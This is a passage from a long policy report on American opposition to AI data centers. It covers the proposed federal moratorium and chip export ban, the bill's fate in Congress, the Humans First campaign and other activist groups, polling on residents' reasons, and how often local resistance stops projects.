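| Affected communities can approve or reject them | Catlett, the Ohio charter votes |
| They receive no government subsidies | Port Washington, Texas |
| They create union jobs with strong labor standards | Tucson, where the building trades wanted the work |

The last five conditions concern buildings, and towns or states could demand similar ones on their own. No town council could fulfill the first two, which concern AI itself.

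The first condition would let the federal government block the release of an AI product. Reviewers would have to find that the product is "safe and effective", the standard the Food and Drug Administration applies to new drugs, and that it does not threaten privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity". The bill leaves the details to a later law, including which products would need approval and how to test for a threat to humanity. A review at release would also miss a dangerous model that a company used only internally.

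Some of the other conditions would be very hard to meet if Congress took them literally. When power is scarce, almost any large data center raises electricity prices for somebody, as PJM's auctions showed. But Congress would judge for itself whether it had met the conditions. It could also ignore them and repeal the ban, because one Congress can't bind the next.

Even so, the ban would change who benefits when Congress does nothing. Companies can now build while Congress argues, so those that dislike regulation can wait. Under the ban, waiting would cost them money, which would give them a reason to accept rules they disliked. They would presumably lobby for repeal first, but repeal would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote to override a veto, and most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate. Forty-one senators could therefore block repeal until Congress passed AI rules.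 A resident who objects to a substation has no such power over AI companies, and the bill would create it by combining thousands of local objections into a national ban.

The pause would also hurt towns that want a data center, such as Jay, Maine. The consent condition would help them only after the pause ended.

### The ban on chip exports

If American companies couldn't build at home, they could try to build abroad. The bill would make that harder by banning exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without laws comparable to those that would end the American pause. The ban would cover chips, networking equipment and storage equipment, including hardware that a buyer ships on from a third country or transfers to someone else within the same country.

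Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez want the export ban to stop a global race to build dangerous AI, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). A government that wanted American chips would have to regulate AI first.

At first, though, the export ban would probably apply to every country. It would take effect the day the bill became law, and no government seems to have laws that together require approval of AI products, share AI wealth with the public, forbid data center subsidies and guarantee local consent. The United States wouldn't have them yet either, so construction would stop at home while chipmakers lost their sales to AI data centers in Britain and Japan as well as China. Chipmakers would have good reason to fight the bill harder than any developer has fought local opposition.

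### The bill in Congress

The Senate sent the bill to its commerce committee. The House sent its version to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Foreign Affairs Committee, and neither bill had moved further by August, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Nine Democrats joined Ocasio-Cortez in sponsoring the House version. Sanders's office had said in March that AI products must not threaten "the future of humanity", but the Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez used the more cautious phrase "long-term economic and social stability" in *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

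The idea's most powerful supporter is Frank Pallone, who will probably chair the Energy and Commerce Committee from January. He endorsed a national pause in June 2026 because of local opposition. He said in Siegel (2026), *Pallone plots data center crackdown*, that about half a dozen towns in his New Jersey district had adopted moratoria or rejected large projects. By July he was describing the pause as a fallback if he couldn't get federal "guardrails" on pollution, siting and electricity rates. He is using the threat of a moratorium much as Sanders would, but he is asking for less, since none of those guardrails would regulate AI models.

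Democratic leaders have not endorsed the moratorium. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries said it was "not a position that I've articulated" (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*). Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer said that data centers should pay their fair share but that Senate Democrats had not opposed building them.

On November 11, after the midterms, Josh Hawley of Missouri became the first Republican senator to call for a federal moratorium (Merino, 2026, *In first for a GOP senator, Hawley calls for data center moratorium*). His spokesperson said the pause should last until Congress guaranteed that data centers would not raise rates. Hawley did not make AI rules a condition for ending the pause, although he had investigated OpenAI and questioned experts about rogue AI agents (Newsweek, 2026, *Who are Josh Hawley's allies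 in national data center moratorium?*).

A week later, several House Democrats and members-elect urged Congress to pass the Sanders bill (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). They included Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the committee that controls which bills reach the House floor. Chellie Pingree of Maine talked about energy costs, the grid, and air and water pollution.

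The bill will expire with the current Congress in January. Ed Tarnowski of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects someone to introduce a similar one but said its support was unclear (Edwards, 2026, *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*). Even if Jeffries and Schumer changed their minds, Democrats would still lack the two-thirds of each house needed to override Trump's veto.

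The outgoing Congress has moved in the opposite direction. On November 19 the Senate voted 62–33 for a bill to speed up federal approval of power lines, pipelines and other energy projects, with fourteen Democrats in favor. The bill also contains rules meant to keep data centers' power costs off household bills (Henderson, 2026, *Senate Passes Permitting Bill 62 to 33, Heads to the House*). Data center opponents had planned a protest outside Schumer's home against what they called a "dirty data center deal" (Common Dreams, 2026, *'No Blank Checks for Big Tech'*). Congress gave the bill final approval by December 1, and Blum (2026) called it a major boost for the AI boom in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*. The vote shows a weakness in the Sanders strategy, because Congress can offer voters protection from higher power bills while helping companies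 build faster.

### Is construction the public's only leverage?

Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* calls a moratorium "the only leverage we have" to force democratic control over AI. Astra Taylor, a writer and organizer, made a similar case with Saul Levin in The Guardian's *The fight against AI datacenters isn't just about tech* (2026). In Democracy Now!'s *Astra Taylor on AI Data Center Resistance*, she argued that people without millions of dollars or a direct line to Trump can influence AI only through protest and disruption, and that data centers give them "local chokepoints" where they can do so.

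The word "only" goes too far. *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), by security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders, suggests that states can also regulate AI and tax the computing it uses, and that governments can develop public alternatives to the companies' models. Virginia has already passed a tax on data centers' electricity. Taylor would probably answer that such laws also need public pressure, particularly when the industry's super PAC started with $140 million (Brookings, *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power*, 2026). A dispute over a proposed building does draw people to meetings more often than a bill on model testing does.

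Supporters also assume that stopping construction would make the companies bargain over AI. This rarely works locally, because a threat produces a bargain only if whoever makes it can withdraw it in exchange for something. Residents of Port Washington can win money, a quieter cooling system or a promise about water, but they can't offer OpenAI a building permit in return for safer models, and they would have no way to check that OpenAI had kept its side of the deal. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* adds that developers respond to some local refusals by moving to nearby places with weaker protections. This is an argument for acting nationally, because Congress can both stop construction and write rules for AI.

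Schneier and Nathan Sanders think AI companies may even prefer to fight over data centers. In their view, the companies can "live with a significant fraction of proposals being defeated" while they take over whole industries and gain political power. The companies can also win when a project matters enough. Officials in Saline Township, Michigan, voted against a campus backed by OpenAI and Oracle, but the developers sued and got a settlement that let them build it.

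That criticism applies more to town-by-town opposition than to a national ban, which no AI company could ignore. Schneier and Nathan Sanders raise another problem that does affect the bill, which is that developers are making models smaller. Some models already run on phones. If much of AI's work moved out of large data centers, a ban on building them would give Congress less bargaining power.

Brookings treats the local fights as a proxy for the larger question of whether democratic institutions or a few executives will control AI, much as Bernie Sanders does. If this view is right, cheaper electricity won't satisfy residents, and Sanders's bill addresses what they really want. But polling on why people oppose data centers doesn't clearly support it, and Pallone and Hawley have both acted as though electricity bills mattered more.

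### China and other countries

Holly Buck, a professor of environment and sustainability at the University at Buffalo, makes a left-wing case against a moratorium in *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (Jacobin, 2026). She expects a moratorium to increase the concentration of wealth that its supporters oppose, and warns against sending the burdens of data centers to places with weaker protections. She would rather regulate AI as a public utility.

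A construction ban could enrich the companies that already own data centers. SpaceX, for example, could probably charge Anthropic more for computing capacity if nobody were allowed to build a competing site. Buck's warning about other places is a strong objection to a town or state pause, but the export ban partly addresses it at the national level. Taylor replies that she likes the idea of democratic control, but that the public needs leverage to get it.

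Supporters also have to explain what happens if China keeps building. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum and Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, say a moratorium would surrender America's lead in AI. The New Republic's *What Bernie and AOC Get Wrong About Data Centers* replies that many countries are looking for someone to take the first step toward governing AI together, and that Americans should show that a free country can control a powerful technology through public debate. It does not say what the United States should do if no other country follows.

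The export ban is a more practical answer because it would restrict China's supply of American hardware, though it would not stop China from making its own chips or using the ones it has. Schneier and Nathan Sanders also point out that Chinese labs are finding ways to make models near the frontier smaller and cheaper to run, so a shortage of chips may hold them back less over time. American companies could keep using their existing data centers, so the American lead wouldn't disappear immediately. A one-year pause would therefore be much less risky than the one in the bill, which has no end date and would last until Congress had met every condition.

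### Whose cause is it?

The New Republic mainly criticizes Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez for making a popular demand sound partisan. Its writer, who lives in rural North Carolina, supports a pause but thinks the bill leans too heavily on redistribution, job losses and climate justice. Local opponents talk more about water, land, electricity and who gets to decide. Conservatives who agree with them on those subjects could come to see the campaign as "someone else's cause".

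The evidence since the article appeared mostly supports this. Many Trump voters in Ohio backed local restrictions, but all ten original sponsors of the House bill were Democrats. Hawley called for his own moratorium, with a condition almost any voter could accept. Other Republicans want to take up the issue too. Kevin Roberts, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, told Republicans after the midterms that they had made an "underappreciated mistake" on data centers, according to *The BAAJA Data Center Trap* (Symons, 2026).

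A bill that dropped everything conservatives dislike might also drop most of what Sanders wants from AI companies. A broad coalition could easily agree on electricity rates. Pre-release approval of AI products might also attract Republicans, since Hawley has shown interest in AI risks, but sharing AI companies' wealth and requiring union labor probably would not. Sanders put all of these into one bill, so a senator who wants pre-release approval has to accept the rest.

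### Should people worried about AI risk support it?

Andy Masley, who disputes most claims about data centers' water use, fears catastrophic risks from advanced AI. He nonetheless thinks the backlash against data centers is neutral to somewhat harmful for AI safety, though he stresses that he is unsure.

Masley suspects that voters will see a candidate who wants to ban data centers as tougher on AI than one who wants strict rules to stop AI companies from causing a catastrophe. He worries that once a moratorium passes, any proposal to regulate frontier models will seem like an unnecessary second AI bill.

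Texas offers some support for this. Abbott's pause did nothing about AI models. When permitting resumed, Hawking (2026) recalled in *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition* that Gina Hinojosa's campaign had predicted he would probably lift the pause right after the election. But Abbott lost, so voters can't have given him much credit for the pause. Groups that favor stricter AI safety rules also did well in the midterms, which suggests that opposition to data centers hasn't pushed their issue aside.

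Masley's objection applies less to the Sanders bill than to the plans more likely to pass, because the bill makes regulation of AI products a condition for resuming construction. Congress could pass Hawley's guarantee on rates and Pallone's rules on pollution and siting, claim to have been tough on AI, and leave the models unregulated.

Masley also worries that if the campaign convinces people that AI wastes enormous amounts of water for nothing, they may find it harder to believe that AI is becoming powerful and dangerous. Others who fear superintelligence add that politicians could dismiss future AI rules as left-wing environmentalism if the two causes became linked. They would rather campaign for an international treaty. These are reasonable concerns about the movement's slogans, but they apply less to the bill, whose findings don't rely on water. A person worried about AI risk could support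 the bill and still correct false claims about water. Masley wants AI safety advocates to build ties with data center opponents, as long as the advocates are honest with them.

Another objection, from Masley, is that restrictions on new data centers mostly make AI slower and more expensive for ordinary users, while companies continue to train frontier models at perhaps a dozen large campuses. The public would then have less experience of what AI can do as the models improved. A national ban would affect training as well, but a company with a fixed supply of chips could still put training first. Masley also notes that large campuses make it easier to know where frontier training happens. Local limits such as Ohio's 25-megawatt bans could push companies toward smaller, scattered sites, but the federal bill would cover those sites too if companies used them for AI at scale.

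Masley writes that the main way he could be wrong is if the backlash leads to a national moratorium with strict export controls, which he considers "within the window of possibly good governance". Sanders has proposed a policy much like this. Masley and the bill's supporters therefore disagree mostly about what the local fights will lead to. By early December 2026, those fights had produced a few state restrictions, several bills about electricity costs and one likely committee chairman willing to threaten a pause, but no federal rules for AI models.

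## Humans First and what opponents of data centers want

Opposition to data centers is more likely to lead to rules for AI models if the opponents want such rules. Humans First is the best-known attempt to combine the two causes. It started in early 2026 as an AI safety project for both left and right. By July it had become a conservative group coordinating protests against data centers.

### From AI safety to the Tea Party

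By May 2025, Joe Allen, a conservative writer who had worked on Steve Bannon's *War Room* show, was summing up his views on AI as "Humans First." Allen mainly objects to transhumanism, the belief that technology can carry people beyond human limits. He thought warnings of an AI catastrophe were exaggerated but could still inspire a popular movement. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that he began discussing such a movement that summer with Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy nonprofit. In January 2026, Zhang and a colleague incorporated the organization that became Humans First, and CAIS lent it money to get started.

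Humans First launched in March with a left-wing and a right-wing "coalition". Dozens of people came to a meeting in a New York church hall, where Allen represented the right. One of the organizers, Jeremy Ornstein, was known for his work with the Sunrise Movement, a left-wing climate group. A month later the partnership had ended and Humans First relaunched as a group of "grassroots conservatives", according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026).

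Amy Kremer, who had led the right-wing coalition, became its chair. Kremer was an early organizer of the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009, and she helped organize the Trump rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021. The left-wing coalition was supposed to become a separate organization, but its leader, Alexander McCoy, left during the changeover. Allen also left, because he had wanted a movement without political parties.

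Kremer told the Washington Examiner that the joint project had been a great idea in theory but that left and right use different language and work in different ways. Transformer reports that opponents of AI regulation, some of them close to Trump, were calling Humans First a front for left-wing donors, and that this also seems to have influenced the decision to make it purely conservative.

The former partners still held similar views on AI itself. In May, more than 60 Trump supporters, including Bannon, signed a Humans First letter asking the president to have the most powerful new models examined and approved before release. Bernie Sanders's bill would require something very similar.

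### The July protests

Opponents of data centers held 142 protests in 42 states on July 18, 2026, according to Reuters' *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* (2026). The count probably came from Humans First, which coordinated the day and invited local groups to sign up their own events. Texas had the most, with 18.

No one, including Humans First, had a national count of protesters. About a dozen people protested in Atlanta, another dozen in Tyler, Texas, and around 50 in California's Imperial County. Transformer found more than 30 in Kenilworth, New Jersey, where CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, plans a data center. If those four events were typical, which they may not have been, the whole day drew about 4,000 people. By comparison, more than 1,000 came to a single meeting about Project Blue in Tucson. The protests showed that the movement was widespread,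 but not that Humans First could draw large crowds.

Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* reported that when Kremer announced the protests, she attacked both the data centers and "the dangerous AI systems being built within them". But the website advertising the rallies listed concerns about secrecy, water use, air pollution, national security, energy, land use and noise, nearly all of which someone could share without having any opinion about AI.

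The organizers' demands were also mostly local. They wanted developers to be open about their plans, protect water and other resources, provide benefits such as well-paid union jobs, and face consequences for broken promises. Kremer and some other organizers told Reuters they did not support moratoria like New York's. Kremer may have withheld her support because she wants to change the mind of Trump, whose administration is trying to speed up construction, and because statewide pauses were still a Democratic policy in mid-July. That changed within weeks, when Greg Abbott announced one in Texas.

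Some people at Kremer's protests wanted more than she did, including the marchers in Kenilworth, who wanted to stop data center development altogether. Few of the marchers knew much about Humans First. Renee Spaziani, who helped organize the march, learned only that day about Kremer's part in the January 6 rally. "My focus is on opposing the data center," she told Transformer.

### Other national campaigns

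In the spring of 2026, Evitable, a nonprofit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, and two partner groups published a count of local Facebook groups that oppose data centers. They found 268 groups in 37 states with more than 360,000 members in total, four times as many as in December 2025, according to OK Energy Today's *Growing technology battles*. Their report also lists the groups' donation pages.

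The membership figure may overstate the number of committed opponents, since one person can join several groups and joining takes only a click. It also can't be compared directly with Data Center Watch's count of more than 800 groups, which draws on sources besides Facebook. But the growth is hard to dismiss, and it came before Humans First organized its national protests.

Evitable's chief executive, David Krueger, is an AI researcher who worries about superintelligence. But when he presented the report, he talked about residents who had to fight to get their concerns addressed and projects rushed through without their consent. Matthew Shaw, who co-wrote the report, mentioned power bills, water, noise, pollution and nondisclosure agreements.

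Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, wants to stop construction everywhere. In June 2026 it launched the Stop Data Centers Coalition, which supports the Sanders bill. More than 500 organizations have joined its call for a national halt, up from about 230 that signed a similar letter to Congress in 2025. Food & Water Watch's *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech's AI Data Centers* (2026) bases its case mainly on electricity rates, water, the climate and the power of technology billionaires.

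The coalition's members have achieved more concrete results than Humans First has. By the coalition's account, one member helped communities stop at least a dozen projects in Indiana, and another worked with partners to pass at least 17 local moratoria in North Carolina. These figures come from campaigners, and other people worked on the same fights.

The environmental group most opposed to data center construction also backs a bill that would regulate AI models. The group founded to regulate AI models would let construction continue. Both recruit people by talking about how data centers affect nearby residents.

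### Do donors or China drive the opposition?

Critics of Humans First call it "astroturf", a campaign that hides wealthy backers behind apparently ordinary citizens. They point to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has produced many of the people worried about AI catastrophe. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in that movement, had given CAIS more than $10.5 million by early 2024. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who also invested in Anthropic, backs the foundation, which is now called Coefficient Giving.

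Humans First has indirect financial ties to Open Philanthropy. The Washington Examiner traces the project's early funding to Open Philanthropy, while Transformer, whose own main funder is Coefficient Giving, describes a loan from CAIS. Kremer said her group had taken no money from Moskovitz and he had not donated to CAIS for several years. She also said Humans First was already independent when she joined. But after the July protests it still had not repaid the loan, and she would not say how large it was. The group also did not answer a question about other funders. It could settle much of the argument about its funding by publishing its accounts.

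Even a large loan would not show that AI-risk donors created the wider opposition, because Data Center Watch had counted 142 local groups by March 2025, ten months before Humans First was incorporated. The local groups' fundraising also looks modest. Those in Evitable's report were seeking about $1.4 million in total, and the median campaign asked for $8,000.

The Bull Moose Project, an America First advocacy group, says effective altruists spent $5.9 billion over six years. That total covers left-of-center causes, grantmaking and lobbying of many kinds, so readers can infer almost nothing from it about who pays for a campaign against a rezoning.

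Industry groups have also blamed China for resistance to data centers. They gave Axios examples of posts from accounts in South Asia, Africa and Poland, according to *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim*. Two Facebook pages based in Bangladesh, "Indiana Life" and "Kansas Life", told readers that data centers would harm those states. "Indiana Life" had 44,000 followers.

That is good evidence that foreigners post content about data centers that misleadingly appears local. But none of the accounts described was based in China, and the groups admitted that they could not say precisely how many posts came from China or its proxies. The people running a page in Bangladesh may be working for a government, or they may want the advertising money an angry audience brings. Some of the posts repeated American news stories, so readers could have seen the same claims in the American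 press.

To show that China drives the opposition, investigators would have to connect the accounts to the Chinese government and show that the posts reached many Americans and changed what they thought or did. The groups have asked the congressional intelligence committees to investigate. Representative Jason Smith, a Republican committee chairman, has separately accused American nonprofits of taking Chinese money and stirring up opposition, but his accusation alone does not prove that they were paid. Elena Schlossberg, who was fighting Amazon's power line in Virginia in 2014, told Axios that she knows the opposition is real because people all over the country call her for help. Masley, who thinks many of the opponents' complaints are mistaken, also considers the backlash almost entirely homegrown.

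### How many people object

In March 2026, Gallup asked Americans whether they would favor or oppose "construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence". *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported that 71% were opposed, including 48% who were strongly opposed. Only 53% opposed a nearby nuclear plant in the same survey. Gallup surveyed 1,000 adults, according to Engadget's *Americans really don't want AI data centers close to their homes*.

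Other pollsters got different numbers, partly because they asked different questions. Reuters (2026) reported an Ipsos poll in which 57% would oppose a data center in their community. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* puts the figure at 61%, and the University of Virginia National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) puts it at about 65%. The energy news site Heatmap got the highest result, with 75% opposed in its August poll, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). Heatmap mentions the internet and apps as well as AI before asking about a data center "near where you live".

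| Poll | When, in 2026 | Sample | Opposed | In favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | March 2–18 | 1,000 adults | 71% | 27% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Early June | 4,531 people | 57% | 14% |
| UVA National Security Institute | Published June 17 | About 3,200 adults | 65% | Under 20% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 adult citizens | 61% | 14% |
| NationofChange, for Heatmap | August 8–13 | 2,045 registered voters | 75% | Not given |

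Gallup's result looks much worse for the industry than Annenberg's because Annenberg let people answer that they neither supported nor opposed a data center, and 25% did. Among people who took a side, 81% were opposed in Annenberg's survey and 72% in Gallup's. The wording mattered just as much in the spring, when Annenberg found 49% opposed and Gallup found 71% at about the same time.

Opposition has certainly grown. Among pollsters who repeated their own questions, Annenberg found that opposition rose 12 points in about four months, and Heatmap found that it rose 33 points in a year. In Heatmap's earlier poll, 42% opposed a nearby data center and slightly more supported one.

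In Gallup's survey, 75% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans were opposed. Teirstein and Yoder's *America's data center backlash is bipartisan* reports that Yale researchers found 53% of conservative Republicans opposed a local data center, compared with 44% of moderate Republicans. Anthony Leiserowitz, who runs Yale's climate communication program, said he wasn't sure he had ever seen conservative Republicans closer to liberal Democrats than moderate Republicans were. Conservative opposition gives Kremer an audience, though it may not last. Alex Beauchamp of Food & Water Watch recalled that many Republicans also objected to fracking before it became a partisan issue.

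### The reasons people give

Gallup followed up in April by asking people to explain their answers in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned data centers' use of resources, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% who mentioned energy. About a fifth mentioned local quality of life, a similar share costs, and 16% pollution or noise.

Masley calculates that far fewer, between 14% and 27%, mentioned AI, depending on how much two of Gallup's categories overlap. He concludes that the backlash is mostly about data centers and what people have heard about them, rather than AI, and blames years of alarming news coverage. He admits that this conclusion suits him, since he has spent much of his time correcting alarming claims about data centers.

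The University of Virginia researchers also asked an open question, and the opponents' most common words were water, resources and environment. But when the researchers listed five possible influences, including AI development, nearly 80% of opponents said all five had affected their view. Most opponents don't bring up AI themselves, though they agree that it matters to them when asked.

The same survey asked people who did not support a local data center what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, and 22% wanted more than $1 million. Someone who believes the data center will help end humanity should not accept it for $10,000. But the rebate was hypothetical, and people who expect companies to build the data center somewhere anyway could reasonably take the money.

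In *The Infrastructure Divide* (November 2026), Koyama, Chen and Saxena studied what people write about data centers without a pollster asking. They collected 798 Reddit posts and had a language model label each one as for, against or neither. They then used software to group the model's explanations of the 243 opposing posts by similarity.

| Main theme of opposing posts | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
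| Scarce resources, mainly water and electricity | 104 | 42.8% |
| Secrecy and disputed approvals | 83 | 34.2% |
| Political calls to stop or pause construction | 31 | 12.8% |
| Who benefits and who pays | 20 | 8.2% |
| No clear group | 5 | 2.1% |

None of the groups is about the dangers of AI. But the most popular Reddit posts came from the political group, and many were about Sanders's call for a pause. Reading only those posts would have made the movement seem more political than it was.

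The method probably exaggerates the share of posts about resources. Koyama and colleagues told the model to count any worry about water, electricity, money or health as opposition, but gave it no such rule for worries about AI. They also searched for posts about data centers, so they would have missed people who attack AI without mentioning them. The researchers point out that Reddit users are not typical of people in the towns where companies build. Some of the posts were also about Canada. Still, the results agree with Gallup's findings.

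### The case that it is about AI

A Vox headline puts the opposite view: "Americans don't know how to fight AI. So they're fighting data centers." Brookings quotes it approvingly, and Axios' *The coming data center comms offensive* (2026) similarly calls data centers a stand-in for anxieties about AI, jobs and inequality. On this view, opponents raise concerns about water because a zoning board will listen to them.

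The best evidence that opposition to data centers is partly about the AI industry comes from a University of Virginia experiment that compared data centers with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026) reports that people opposed data centers even more than nuclear plants, and that distrust of developers, big technology companies and the federal government explained this opposition better than closeness to the site did. The researchers concluded that people weigh the pros and cons of the other facilities but use data centers to pass judgment on the AI industry (UVA National Security Institute, *Data Center Opinion Monitor*, 2026). "We think people are channeling that resistance into data centers," said Maura Austin, one of the researchers (Kutner, *UVA study says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers*,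 2026).

That conclusion goes further than the comparison allows, because a data center differs from a warehouse in many ways besides AI. For example, respondents thought a data center would bring fewer local jobs, which is an objection to the facility rather than to AI. Respondents may also distrust developers because of how those companies behave locally. In Tucson, the county kept the name of the company behind Project Blue secret for two years, which gave residents reason to distrust the company regardless of their views on AI.

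An earlier survey for Harvard suggested the opposite. In November 2025, Stephen Ansolabehere asked 1,000 Americans about four kinds of nearby projects and scored their answers from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support). Data centers scored 0.51, between a petrochemical plant at 0.37 and a car factory at 0.57, according to Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026). The effect people expected on their community's quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as any other factor he measured, including electricity prices. He concluded that people judge data centers much as they judge other industrial projects.

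The two studies may disagree because opinion changed between them. In Ansolabehere's survey, nearly two-thirds of people expected a data center to create long-term jobs. If many of them had stopped believing that by 2026, opposition would have grown even if nobody had changed their mind about AI.

The Annenberg survey supports this explanation. While opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points, the share of people who expected AI to harm the country fell only from 42% to 39%. Heavy users of AI were much more optimistic about it than people who never used it, but 60% of them opposed data centers, compared with 64% of people who never used AI. If dislike of AI were driving the opposition, the gap should have been much larger. Dislike of AI could still have made people readier to believe bad news about data centers.

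The Pew Research Center found that living near an existing or planned data center made little difference to people's views, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). That could be because the buildings are a symbol, as Vox argues, or because everyone has seen the same news stories about water, as Masley argues.

Many opponents still want limits on AI. In the Annenberg survey, 61% of adults opposed a local data center and 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. At least 29% of adults must therefore hold both views, so nearly half of the opponents, and probably more, want stricter regulation. A politician who offered it would find many supporters among them, even though most joined the movement for another reason.

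In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, which advocates for AI regulation, polled 1,007 likely voters to measure how much such rules would matter. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* reports that 57% wanted to keep out a data center that came with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% wanted to keep out one that came with safety guardrails. That is a large drop, but "guardrails" sounds reassuring to almost anyone, and the reported results don't compare guardrails with a guarantee about water or bills. When Public First (2026), a polling company, made people choose between concerns, they focused on resources and costs.

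### An experiment that could separate the two

A better experiment would describe a building with the same size, noise and electricity use to everyone, and randomly vary four other details. Otherwise, people might object to an AI data center because they assume it is bigger than an ordinary one.

| Change to the proposal | If people object to the building | If people object to AI |
|---|---|---|
| It runs hospital records and video instead of AI | Little effect | Opposition falls sharply |
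| The developer guarantees no harm to water supplies or bills | Opposition falls sharply | Little effect |
| The law requires safety tests for AI models | Little effect | Opposition falls |
| The site is in another state | Opposition falls sharply | Little effect |

The answer would probably be a mixture, and the experiment would show how much each change matters. About 3,000 respondents would normally be enough to detect a five-point effect from any of the four changes, because every respondent helps test all of them. The University of Virginia team has already collected more than 7,300 responses for its surveys, so cost shouldn't be an obstacle.

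Answering a survey commits people to nothing, so the researchers could end the experiment by letting participants sign one of two real petitions, for local guarantees or for rules on AI models. They should also repeat the experiment with members of the local Facebook groups, because most people who tell a pollster that they oppose a data center will never go to a hearing, and the few who do may want something different.

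## When local resistance stops a project

Opponents can bargain over AI safety or anything else only if they can stop a data center that a company wants to build. The table compares eight of the best-known attempts.

| Case | Main grievance | Who decided | When opponents acted | Result by early December 2026 | Did the project move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tucson | Water | City council, county board, state utility commission | Before the city's vote on annexation | City refused, but a redesigned project is under construction | No, it stayed on the same site |
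| Memphis and Southaven | Air pollution, noise | County and state air regulators, federal court | After the turbines were running | Temporary turbines must stop by July 2027; computing unaffected | xAI kept its Memphis sites and put more turbines in Mississippi |
| Georgia | Power bills | Elected utility commission | Elections before and after the commission approved new power plants | Democrats take control in January; the approval stands | No single project at issue |
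| Virginia and New Jersey | Power bills | Governors, legislatures, utility regulators | State elections | New rates and taxes, no halt | No single project at issue |
| Town referendums | Tax breaks, land, water, noise | Voters | Anywhere from before a proposal to during construction | Dozens of restrictions; four rezonings overturned in Wilmington, Ohio | Too early to tell |
| Maine, New York, Texas | Power bills, grid, water | Governors and legislatures | While projects waited for permits or grid connections | Veto in Maine, pause in New York, four-month delay in Texas | Too early to tell |
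| Federal bill | Jobs and AI risk, plus local costs | Congress | Would apply at every stage | Still in committee | Export ban would limit moves abroad |
| Humans First | Secrecy, water, AI itself | Local officials and the president | Protests at many stages | No known cancellation | No single project at issue |

A refusal tends to stop a project when the developer still needs the approval and has no alternative. Wilmington is the clearest success for opponents, because voters removed zoning that a specific project still needed. Tucson also refused Beale water that its project needed, but Beale found another source and built on the same land. xAI's first site needed no rezoning, so opponents had little to use except pollution law. Voters in Georgia, Virginia and New Jersey mostly influenced who would pay for the electricity.

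Heatmap estimated that developers cancel roughly 40% of the data center projects that face sustained local opposition, according to Bisnow's *'Playing Catch-Up'*. In January 2026, residents or activists were contesting 99 of 770 planned data centers, though many of those campaigns were presumably too new or too small to count as sustained.

### Withdrawn before the vote

Developers often withdraw projects before officials vote on them. *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez, 2026), a report for the consulting firm Carbon Direct, examined 46 projects that opponents had stopped or stalled between January 2024 and May 2026. Developers withdrew 20 of them before a formal vote, while officials rejected only seven. Another 14 had stalled because of moratoria, court orders, elections or unresolved rezoning debates.

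Withdrawing a project can be a tactic. In September 2025 Google withdrew a $1 billion project in Indianapolis minutes before the decisive council vote. It could then refile after three months instead of the year it would have had to wait after a refusal. In April 2025, however, supervisors in Pittsylvania County, Virginia, voted 5–2 not to let the developer Balico withdraw its plan for a data center campus and a 3,500-megawatt gas plant, and then refused the rezoning 6–1.

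A demand for openness is sometimes enough to stop a project. A company dropped a $10 billion proposal in Columbia County, Wisconsin, after the town chair said the process had to be public, as Kertscher (2026) reported in *$10 Billion Data Center Proposal in Central Wisconsin Dropped*.

Gutierrez also looked at who lives within three miles of the 46 sites. The median household income was about $82,000, slightly above the national median of $77,000. Only four sites were in areas that exceeded the EPA's environmental justice threshold for residents of color, and only two were in areas that exceeded it for low income. He concludes that the places most exposed to pollution rarely appear in the record of successful opposition. South Memphis fits that description, but because Gutierrez didn't study failed campaigns, his figures can't show whether poorer places lose more often or simply get fewer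 proposals. His list of successes also includes Project Blue, which is now under construction.

### Who adopts restrictions, and when

Unlike a withdrawal, a local restriction can block later projects too. Miklian, who counted November's ballot questions, also matched 2,191 data center projects with 603 local restrictions. Governments in 445 counties, about one in seven nationwide, adopted those restrictions between January 2017 and October 2026. They adopted 534 of the restrictions in 2026.

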